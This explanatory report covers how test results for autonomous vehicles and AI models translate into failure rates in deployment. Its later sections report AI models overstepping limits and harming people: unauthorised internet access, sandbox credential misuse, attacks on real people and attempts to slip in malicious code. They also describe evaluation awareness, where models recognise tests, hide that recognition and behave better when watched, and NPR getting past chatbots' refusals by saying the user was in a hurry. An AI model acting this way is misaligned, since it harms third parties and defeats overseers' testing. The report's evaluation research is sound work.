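Narrowing the range requires an assumption. If we assume that the system fails hard tasks at most 20 times as often as easy ones, its failure rate in deployment is at most 18.1%, but nothing in the easy tests supports the number 20. Assumptions are easier to defend when they fill small gaps between tested cases. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) test basic driving skills and assume that a vehicle that avoids a collision in one case will probably avoid one in similar cases. They treat a smaller range of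 cases as similar when the tested case is harder.

A failure-free record has the same problem, because the rule of three uses only the number of miles. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle*, point out that a car that safely drives a mile through midtown Manhattan at 6 p.m. gets the same upper bound on its death rate as if it had driven that mile on empty streets at 3 a.m. They propose limiting the claim to the tested conditions. Their method draws a boundary around the combinations of speed and distance in the data, then bounds the probability that the vehicle will leave that region.

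### Testing dangerous situations on purpose

A tester can also choose unusual conditions and then correct for that choice. Suppose that on one trip in 10,000, another driver runs a red light in front of the test vehicle. The vehicle crashes in 5% of these cases and never otherwise, so its true crash rate is 5 per million trips. A thousand ordinary trips would almost certainly produce no crash.

In a simulator, the tester can make someone run the light on half of the trips. A thousand trips then include about 500 dangerous ones and 25 crashes. The tester multiplies each crash by a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002, because the test made the danger 5,000 times as common as it is in traffic. The estimate is 25 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000, or 5 crashes per million trips, which matches the true rate in traffic. Observing 25 crashes in ordinary traffic would take about 5 million trips.

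This method, called importance sampling, improves precision here because the extra tests go to the situations that cause failures, whereas most of the tests in the set with 900 easy tasks were where they were least useful.

Real traffic has many kinds of danger. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when a surrounding car should do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The rest of the time, the surrounding cars behaved as people do in recorded traffic. Most moments in traffic carry no risk and the network learns nothing from them, so the researchers removed them from the training data. In one example, they discarded 99.3% of the time steps.

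Each test drive x then gets the weight:

weight = P(x) ÷ q(x)

P(x) is the probability of that sequence of manoeuvres in natural traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the test. The estimate is unbiased only if the overlap condition holds, which here means that q(x) is above zero for every sequence that could occur in natural traffic and lead to a crash.

In simulated tests of 400 metres on a two-lane highway, the vehicle crashed about once in 310 tests, compared with once in 6.3 million in simulated natural traffic. Without weights, the first rate would make the vehicle look 20,000 times as dangerous as it was. With weights, the two methods' estimates agreed. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 weighted tests, instead of 190 million in simulated natural traffic.

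They also drove a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each.

"Unbiased" in this study means the weighted estimate matches simulated natural traffic on average. Whether it matches real roads depends on the simulation, which covered road layouts and moving vehicles but not, for example, weather.

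### Later versions of accelerated testing

Some of the same researchers have since tried to turn this into a driving test that an independent body could run. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. After about 3,500 laps of a simulated town, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. They note that commercial systems such as Waymo's may perform better.

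The tests also exposed a fault that nobody was looking for. If another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, the vehicle planned a new path and then got stuck. The developers fixed the fault.

Simulated human drivers in the same town had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash data. The rates agree partly because the researchers had adjusted how often simulated drivers make mistakes until the mix of crash types resembled real statistics.

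A larger gap is that the software received the exact positions of other road users instead of having to detect them. A crash caused by failing to detect a pedestrian could not happen in this test, so the 3.01 contains no information about such crashes.

Liu and colleagues also ran the separate test of basic skills, which Autoware passed in 6 of 14 categories. Autoware collided in 79% of runs in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. The researchers chose these cases to cover several levels of risk and did not weight them by how often they occur. The 79% is therefore good evidence of a serious weakness, but it cannot be used to predict how often the vehicle would hit people.

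Another 2026 study chose test cases from recorded human driving. According to Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (2026), the team took about 300,000 random segments from a database of 33 million miles, weighted safety-critical moments differently from everyday driving, and then reduced the segments to a small set of cases that still represented the whole.

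Weng and colleagues object to importance sampling in general because its accuracy depends on an importance function, the q(x) above, that nobody can prove is accurate. In a simulator, this objection applies more to P(x). The testers program the dangerous traffic themselves, so they know q(x) exactly, but they have to estimate how common each danger is on real roads. If they estimate red-light running at half its true rate, every crash caused by red-light running will count half as much as it should.

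### Known and unknown weights

A tester who makes every other driver run a red light knows how much more often this happens in the test than on real roads, and can weight the results to correct for it. A company that launches in a sunny suburb has also selected its conditions, but it can't correct its results this way because it didn't draw the city from a list with known probabilities, and a city it would never have considered had no chance of selection. Feng Guo, one of the Virginia Tech researchers, describes this as a potential selection bias that arises because "you select the safety environment for initial deployments".

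An analyst can sometimes reconstruct the weights afterwards, as with Waymo's mileage by map cell, but not for factors that nobody recorded. Even after reweighting, Allcott's forecast for the energy-saving letters was too high.

A small test with known weights can therefore predict a failure rate better than a much larger record with unknown weights. However, known weights correct only for the tester's own selection, and a simulator may leave out dangers that nobody thought to include.

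### Pricing insurance for a new city

An insurer has to price coverage for a robotaxi service in a new city before the service has any record there. In June 2026, Jang, who also compared types of crash, proposed borrowing evidence from other cities according to how similar they are to the new one, in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*.

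The data are 648 Waymo crashes reported to NHTSA between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. Jang began with a standard insurance method, which blends a city's own crash rate with the overall average of 5.59 crashes per million miles. The weight given to a city's own rate depends on how many miles Waymo has driven there.

| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Weight on own record | Blended rate |
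| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.394 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.455 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.315 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.115 | 6.12 |

For Phoenix, the blended rate is 0.455 × 2.90 + 0.545 × 5.59 = 4.37.

Austin's rate is probably much too high. Jang allocated miles to cities according to their shares of Waymo's cumulative total at the end of 2025, which understates the miles driven in a city where the service is growing quickly. By those shares, Austin had about 10.8 million miles at the end of 2025, and it had 21.1 million by June 2026, according to Waymo's later release. Austin therefore added about 10 million miles in six months, but Jang's method assigns it only 7.3 million for most of a year.

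A new city has no record to blend, so Jang's main model measures how similar it is to the existing cities. The model divides seven cities into 5,239 small cells and describes each cell by its roads, junctions, population, land use and crashes involving human drivers. A neural network learns to place cells with similar human-driver crash rates close together. Averaging the cells gives a similarity score for each pair of cities, where 1 means identical, and the forecast relies most on the most similar cities.

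| New city | Most similar city | Similarity | Forecast, crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miami | San Francisco | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.045 to 11.3 |
| Boston | San Francisco | 0.87 | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 |
| Denver | Austin | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 |

Waymo already carried the public in Miami by early 2026, as Liu and colleagues note, but Jang treated it as a hypothetical new city. Jang left out Miami's crashes because they covered only part of the period and had no reliable mileage data. The lack of a mileage figure therefore prevented the best available test of the method. The top of Miami's forecast interval is about 250 times the bottom, so the forecast would be of little use for setting a price.

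All three forecasts are also lower than the rate in any existing city, including the cities they are based on. This is probably because the formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. For the version in nearly all the crash reports, that effect multiplies the crash rate by about six. Including it would raise the forecasts to roughly 4 for Miami, 7 for Boston and 6 for Denver, which is within the range of the existing cities.

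It isn't yet clear that weighting cities by similarity improves predictions. Jang left out each of the four cities in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. Models in which the crash rate could vary by city did far better than one with a single rate for all cities. But the model with learned similarity did no better than one that gave every city equal weight. Jang's simulations suggest that, even if the learned similarity is right, it would take about twelve cities to show an advantage over a simpler measure.

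The forecasts cover reportable crashes regardless of fault, which are more than ten times as common as liability claims, so an insurer would have to supply its own claims data. Jang also warns that a similarity measure based on human crashes may miss hazards specific to automated vehicles, such as construction zones.

### What happened in new cities and on freeways

Waymo's published data on injury crashes allow a rough check of a much simpler forecast, that a new city will have the same crash rate as the old ones. Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles together had 0.68 injury crashes per million miles through June 2026. At that rate, Austin would have had about 14 injury crashes and Atlanta about 6. Austin had about 11 and Atlanta about 7, and chance can easily explain both differences.

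Another forecast assumes that Waymo's percentage advantage over human drivers, rather than its crash rate, stays the same in new cities. It predicts about 13 injury crashes in Austin and 10 in Atlanta, which also fits. The two assumptions would give very different forecasts for a city where human drivers crash unusually often or rarely, but there have been too few crashes so far to choose between them.

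This is encouraging evidence that Waymo's safety record carries over to new cities, at least on surface streets without snow. However, the published figures don't include its newest cities.

Waymo did less well on freeways, although human drivers crash less often there than on surface streets. *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Cars Drive Into Construction Zones* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix areas in November 2025. The company's vehicles began entering closed construction zones five months later.

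The problem continued after the June recall. In November 2026, Waymo recalled 4,488 robotaxis after its vehicles entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and it still had no final fix (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

The surface-street record contained no closed freeway lanes that an analyst could weight more heavily, but a test track with cones and closure signs could have supplied some. Even now, an analyst can't calculate a failure rate from the incident counts without knowing how many freeway closures the vehicles encountered, including those they handled correctly.

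## How AI test conditions differ from real use

The question about Waymo's move onto freeways also applies to language models, because a model can do well on the requests in a test and badly on requests the test left out. Testing a model is much cheaper than driving, and a developer can run thousands of tasks in an afternoon, so small samples are less often the main problem. But a large sample doesn't help if the people, tasks or product in the test differ from those in real use.

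### The driving terms applied to AI models

| Term | In driving | For an AI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain | Roads, areas, speeds, weather | Users, languages, tools, length of interaction, safeguards |
| Exposure | Miles | Requests, conversations or tasks |
| Comparison group | Human drivers in the same places | An older model, a search engine, a professional, or people without AI |
| Confounder | Road type, time of day | Differences in who uses each model and for what |

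Robotaxi companies declare where their vehicles drive, but most chatbots accept almost any request, so their domain is largely whatever people ask, narrowed by safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that a different Anthropic model answers the requests that Fable's safeguards block. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Fable's domain therefore grew between versions, so a comparison of their failure rates in use would reflect both the larger domain and any change in the model.

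Test conditions also include who is asking. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes a research project on how chatbots answer voters. The researchers think it is too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias, but if answers do vary by user, a test with one type of user can't represent all users.

Exposure is harder to define for AI systems than for cars. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have got online, a rate of one case per 47,000 transcripts. It later found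 a fourth case and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which turned up nothing else as severe, so the rate across the wider set was one case per 120 million.

The rate fell by a factor of about 2,500, mainly because the wider search covered many transcripts in which this failure could not have happened. Only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look. Neither rate estimates how often customers would see such behaviour, because the tests ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that released models have.

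How bad a failure rate looks can depend on what it is compared with. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that about a quarter of the time, chatbots failed to correctly debunk false stories. People who don't ask a chatbot will often use a search engine, which also returns false stories, so NPR compared how often each failed to challenge a false story at all.

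Differences between users can confound comparisons of AI models, as they do with Tesla's subscribers. Suppose a company offers its new model only to paying customers, who write clearer requests than other users. The new model may then get fewer complaints than the old one even if it is no better.

### Lin and colleagues' evaluation contract

In their September 2026 paper, Lin and colleagues use driving data to make a general argument about AI. Organisations collect records such as disengagement reports to monitor a system or comply with a rule, and other people then read them as if they were designed to compare systems. Even accurate records can fail to support that comparison.

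Their remedy is an "evaluation contract", which states what must be true for the data to support a particular claim. It covers five possible mismatches. The last column gives invented examples for a shop's customer-service chatbot.

| Mismatch | What the contract should state | Example of the mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construct | The ability in question, and why the measured outcome represents it | The shop counts complaints, but customers don't notice most wrong answers |
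| Exposure | The opportunities over which evaluators measure performance | The shop reports 50 errors but not the number of questions |
| Domain | The conditions that the claim covers | The shop tests in English and then serves customers in Spanish |
| Capture | How evaluators record and classify events | The shop logs only the conversations that customers flag |
| Governance | Who has the data, who chose the comparison and how independent they are | The chatbot's vendor picks both the questions and the rival |

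Under the contract, evaluators first decide what claim they want to assess and then work out what data they need, instead of starting with the logs they have and asking what those support. Lin and colleagues also want developers to plan this before release, because information about exposure may be impossible to recover later.

They see a tension between access and independence, because the company running a system usually has the best data and also the most to gain from a good result. Excluding the company would often make a rigorous evaluation impossible, so they recommend openness about methods, outside audits and independent replication.

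The contract is a checklist of assumptions and includes no method for estimating how much a broken assumption changes the result. Lin and colleagues present it as a concept, based on a single case study, and say its use in other fields needs more investigation. But the mismatches it lists are easy to find in AI testing, and in some cases researchers have measured their effect.

### Scripted questions and real people

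A medical exam question contains the facts needed to answer it, but a person asking a chatbot about their health may leave out the most important symptom. An Oxford-led randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), measured this difference.

The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, read medical scenarios from a set of ten. They had to identify conditions that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do next, such as seeing a GP or calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, any source they liked. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

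| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Tested directly, the models failed to identify conditions about 5% of the time, while people using the same models failed more than 65% of the time. People with a model also did no better than the control group on either measure. Some participants gave the models incomplete information, and some couldn't tell the models' good suggestions from the bad ones.

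Like a Level 2 crash rate, the result measures a person and a system together, but here the person's involvement made it much worse instead of better. Tests with simulated patients didn't predict the failures either, so replacing exam questions with a scripted conversation would not have been enough to reveal them.

The trial is strong evidence that a direct test can badly overstate how useful a model is to the public, but its numbers may not apply to current products. All three models are old, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms. The participants also worked from a written scenario instead of symptoms they felt themselves. A person who is ill might describe the symptoms better, or panic and describe them worse.

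### Short, clean tasks and long, messy ones

Test tasks are often short and have answers that a computer can check, because such tasks are cheap to run and mark. Much real work takes longer and has no agreed answer. If each step of a task goes wrong with probability p, steps fail independently and nobody corrects the errors, then:

failure rate over n steps = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step has a 0.1% chance of failing, a 10-step task fails about 1% of the time and a 500-step task about 39% of the time. An agent (a model that carries out a task by using tools over many steps) may notice and fix its mistakes, which lowers the second figure. An early mistake can also lead to later ones, so these figures are only rough estimates.

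In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a test of Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had previously evaluated. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. One task is too few to estimate a failure rate, but this one required a kind of judgement that tasks with fixed answers may not require.

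By November, METR considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It was less certain about whether the model could fully automate AI research, but thought this unlikely. A score on checkable tasks is good evidence about similar work, but much weaker evidence about work where much of the job is deciding what to measure.

An easy test makes a model look reliable, but when the worry is what a model is able to do, a badly designed hard test can make it look harmless. A company that wants to show its model is too weak to be dangerous gets a reassuring result when the model fails. METR said that even its hardest software tasks could not put an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities, and that it would need more hard tasks to do so.

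### Testing one product and using another

People use a chatbot through a website or an app, which adds instructions, tools and filters to the underlying model. Testers often use the developer interface, or API, which lets a program send thousands of questions but may lack some of those additions.

The difference led to a dispute just before the US midterm elections. The Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, as McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

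Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the testers had done part of the work through the API. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them similar.

The reply addresses the right question, although an internal comparison is weaker evidence than a published one. It also matters which safeguard was missing. In one example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A lack of web search could easily cause that mistake, but a missing filter for harmful requests probably would not. The nonprofit's comparison makes it unlikely that the API explains most of Claude's errors, but the one-in-three figure should not be treated as a precise rate for Claude's website.

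The 13.9% average also depends on the mix of chatbots, so it is a forecast for voters only if they divide their questions among the seven chatbots roughly as the testers did. Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors. About 10% of answers to these questions would be wrong or outdated if every voter used ChatGPT, compared with about 33% if every voter used Claude.

As with crashes, the rate depends on which events are counted. Bot Mutiny reports that 5.9% of answers contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. An earlier study by Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the election answers had at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The two studies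 asked different questions of different chatbots, so the drop from 36% in May to 13.9% in October does not necessarily mean that chatbots improved.

None of these rates measures what voters end up believing, since users may catch a wrong answer by checking it or misunderstand a correct one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studied this more directly in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, which tested how using AI for political information affected people's knowledge.

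Even an outside evaluator with early access may test a different version from the one released. METR based its summary of Mythos 5.2 on an early snapshot and on observations from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. Developers can change a model in that time, as Waymo does with its software between crash reports.

Testing without safeguards can also make a product look less safe than it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, its report on the model's abilities and risks, describes tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production. The model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. This result is a useful warning about the model and about what would happen if the other safeguards failed, but it probably overstates how often the finished product would help with such requests.

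### Choosing which results to publish

An AI developer can test many variants of a model and report only the best one, while a robotaxi company can't redo the same miles until it gets a good result.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined selective reporting of scores on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by having people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. A few companies could test several variants of a model privately and publish only the scores they wanted. The researchers identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4.

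Suppose a developer has 27 equally good variants, each with a true failure rate of 10%, and tests each one on a separate set of 1,000 tasks. The standard error of each result is about 0.95 percentage points. The best of the 27 results will be about two standard errors better than average, so a developer who publishes that result can expect to report a failure rate of about 8%. Every test was fair, but the expected result of a new test on the same variant is still 10%.

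In practice, variants differ in quality, so the best score reflects partly a better model and partly luck. Testing the winning variant again on new tasks would separate the two. A buyer also needs to know whether that variant is the one on sale.

Singh and colleagues also found that the site gave some companies much more data than others. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. In their experiments, training on the site's data improved performance on similar questions by up to 112% in relative terms. A developer can therefore raise its model's ranking by learning what the site's visitors ask and like, without improving the model as much for other users. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis, including how much private testing affected the scores.

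Outside reviewers can reduce selective reporting if they see the unpublished results. For METR's September 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee. METR had ten business days of access and ran only a few tests of its own, so its assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic.

A long list of scores is harder to manipulate than a short one. If a new model were no better than the old one on any of 212 independent tests, about five would still show a statistically significant improvement by chance at the 2.5% level. A company could announce only those five, but a reviewer with the whole list would see the other 207. The reviewer would still rely on the company to include every test, and what readers learn would depend on how freely the reviewer could write. METR drafted its summaries of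 Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic could review and edit them before METR approved the final text.

### When a model recognises the test

Unlike the mismatches described so far, evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition or stated suspicion that it is being tested, has no counterpart in crash data. Waymo's data come from miles driven in ordinary service, so its cars have no separate test to recognise. A model may infer that it is being tested from an artificial scenario or a file that looks like a marking script, and its failure rate may change as a result. The nearest parallel in cars is Volkswagen's emissions software, which detected laboratory tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. Volkswagen's engineers did that on purpose, but a model could learn in training to behave differently when tested without anyone intending it.

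In at least some tests, AI models now often consider whether they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) draws on the institute's testing of models before release. In 96% of cases in one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). A model that considers this possibility may not conclude that it is true, and even that conclusion would not show that the model then behaved differently.

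A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Counting only the cases where a model writes that it suspects a test can therefore miss most of the cases where it recognises one.

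In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers called linear probes on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model. The probes could separate test prompts from prompts in real use. This shows that the model's internal activity contains information that distinguishes the two, but not that this information affects the model's behavior.

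Whether recognition distorts a result can be worked out with the mix formula, treating suspicion as a slice. Let s be the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test and s′ the share in real use. Let f₁ be its failure rate when it suspects a test and f₀ its failure rate on the same tasks when it doesn't. Then:

deployment rate − test rate = (s − s′) × (f₀ − f₁)

Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test cases and 10% of real ones, and fails 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% when it doesn't. Its failure rate would be 1.16% in testing and 4.6% in deployment. AISI's 96% is only one of the two suspicion rates, so it doesn't by itself determine the size or direction of the distortion.

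Comparing suspicious and unsuspicious cases within one test is a poor way to measure f₁ and f₀. With s at 96%, only 40 of 1,000 test cases are unsuspicious, and at a 5% failure rate only two of those would fail. The 40 may also be easier or more realistic than the rest, which could confound the comparison.

In its November 2026 account of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tries to measure more than whether the model recognises a test. An investigator reviews transcripts of behavioural tests, using tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test seems connected to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus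 5.

Cheema fairly objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. A choice influenced by awareness could be a refusal the model would otherwise not have made, or just an added note that the situation looks artificial. Readers therefore have no way to adjust a failure rate for the 43%.

The missing estimate matters because newer models do much better on some tests. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39% of scenarios. Pogorelec reports rates of 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. Better training or greater awareness of being tested could explain the fall. Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed in October over which explained the improved behaviour of newer models, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's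 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The published figures don't show whether training or awareness of being tested explains most of the fall in the failure rate. For a rough calculation, suppose that Mythos 5 had no such awareness and that awareness prevented every failure in the scenarios where it influenced Mythos 5.2. If it influenced the model in 43% of sandbox scenarios, it could reduce the failure rate only from 39% to about 22%, so training would have to explain most of the fall. If the share were close to the 96% in AISI's test, awareness alone could reduce the rate to under 2%. Both shares come from other tests, and nobody has published the share for the sandbox.

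A better experiment changes how strongly the model suspects it is being tested, but keeps the task the same. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes research in which removing awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. Awareness therefore made those models look safer in tests than they were. The size of the effect could be quite different in Mythos 5.2.

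Awareness can also lead to worse behaviour. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it tried to attack real people through the software they relied on.

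Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often concluded in its reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief about being in a test therefore can't excuse all of its behaviour, and the researchers advise treating such actions as important evidence of a problem even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

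If a model took more risks because it believed nothing was real, f₁ would be higher than f₀ in the formula. A test could then overstate how often the model would do harm in ordinary use, but the model would still be dangerous whenever it mistook real work for a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

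### Tests that look for failure

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and a stress test puts it in unusually difficult conditions. Both make failure more likely, so their failure rates are usually higher than in everyday use. A robotaxi company that starts in an easy suburb does the opposite, by testing where failures are less likely.

In its own election test, for example, NPR asked five chatbots about races in New York while posing as three different voters. All five declined to recommend candidates at first, but NPR got around most of the refusals by saying the user was in a hurry. After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini had given lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative voters. OpenAI objected that the experiment deliberately sought a particular response and was "not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT".

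OpenAI is right that four chatbots out of five is not a rate for ordinary conversations. Anthropic found requests for who or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in a sample from late September. Unless the share rose a lot as the election approached, few conversations could have produced such a list. (The figure doesn't answer the separate criticism about wrong deadlines, because a question about registration isn't a request for voting advice.)

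But the test did reveal a failure that a tester who stopped after the first reply would have missed, because the first replies were all refusals. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center told NPR that a rule against recommending candidates "has to work every time". One counterexample is enough to show that a rule doesn't work every time, however rarely voters say that they are in a hurry.

Claims about everyday risk depend on how often people make trick requests in real use. Suppose red-teamers write 1,000 trick requests and 200 of them get a harmful answer, a failure rate of 20%. If one real request in 100,000 uses a trick like these, and other requests never cause the problem, the everyday rate is one in 500,000. Reporting only the 20% would greatly exaggerate the risk to an ordinary user. But a service with 100 million requests a day would still give about 200 harmful answers daily, which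 readers could miss if they saw only the everyday rate.

Unlike road hazards such as flooded streets, attackers can choose conditions that make an AI system fail. If a trick works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries it 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The average failure rate across all users' requests would barely reflect this attacker's success. For deliberate misuse, a more useful measure is how much time and skill an attacker needs to succeed. Red-teaming can estimate this, even though its failure rate is a poor guide to how often the system fails in ordinary conversations.

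## Estimating failure rates in deployment from AI evaluations

### What a clean test result shows

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 1,000 prompts and finds no harmful answers. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. If people use the chatbot 10 million times a day, that rate would produce about 30,000 harmful answers daily. The true number may be zero, but 1,000 prompts are too few to show it. To rule out more than 10 harmful answers a day, the developer would need about 3 million prompts without a failure.

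Even the 0.3% bound applies only if the prompts resemble real use. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on very hard hacking exercises in which the model could cheat by attacking a nearby system that was out of bounds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that it never did. AISI ran the same model through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. The model took malicious actions, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software, in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use. OpenAI warns that its own result covers only two planted systems and is limited evidence about other tasks.

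### Error bars for related prompts and repeated answers

If a share p of n independent tests fail, the standard error of the failure rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 20 failures in 1,000 tests, the rate is 2% and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%.

Tests of an AI system are often not independent of each other. *Please Reach Out* (2026) examined whether models refer people to professional help after they disclose mental health problems. It reworded each item from a depression questionnaire and an anxiety questionnaire five times, then combined the prompts with different contexts. A model that handles one wording of an item badly will probably handle the others badly too, so the paper averaged the results for each of the 42 symptoms and calculated the standard error from those 42 averages. This is cautious because it treats all the prompts about one symptom as a single piece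 of evidence.

*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives a formula from survey research for the loss of precision:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of answers in each group and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be about as informative.

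*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 100 answers to each of 90 prompts, or 9,000 answers per model. The table shows roughly what 9,000 answers without a failure would establish for different values of ρ.

| Correlation within a prompt | Equivalent independent answers | Upper bound after no failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9,000 | 0.03% |
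| 0.1 | 826 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 178 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 90 | 3.3% |

Sampling more answers to the same prompts gives a better estimate for those 90 prompts but no evidence about other prompts. The usual remedy is to average the scores for each prompt and calculate the standard error across prompts. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for this, cites earlier work in which the corrected standard errors were more than three times the uncorrected ones. Understating the standard error by a factor of three is equivalent to overstating the number of tests ninefold.

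A comparison between two models is more precise if both answer the same prompts and the analyst uses the difference between their results on each prompt. Many published rankings still place one model above another when the data are too weak to show which is better. When *evalci* reanalysed a public comparison, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

Error bars also leave out disagreement about what a failure is. In the study with 90 prompts, the ratio between models' failure rates changed when the researchers counted gibberish or a missing refusal as a failure.

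### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to make test prompts resemble real use is to take them from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

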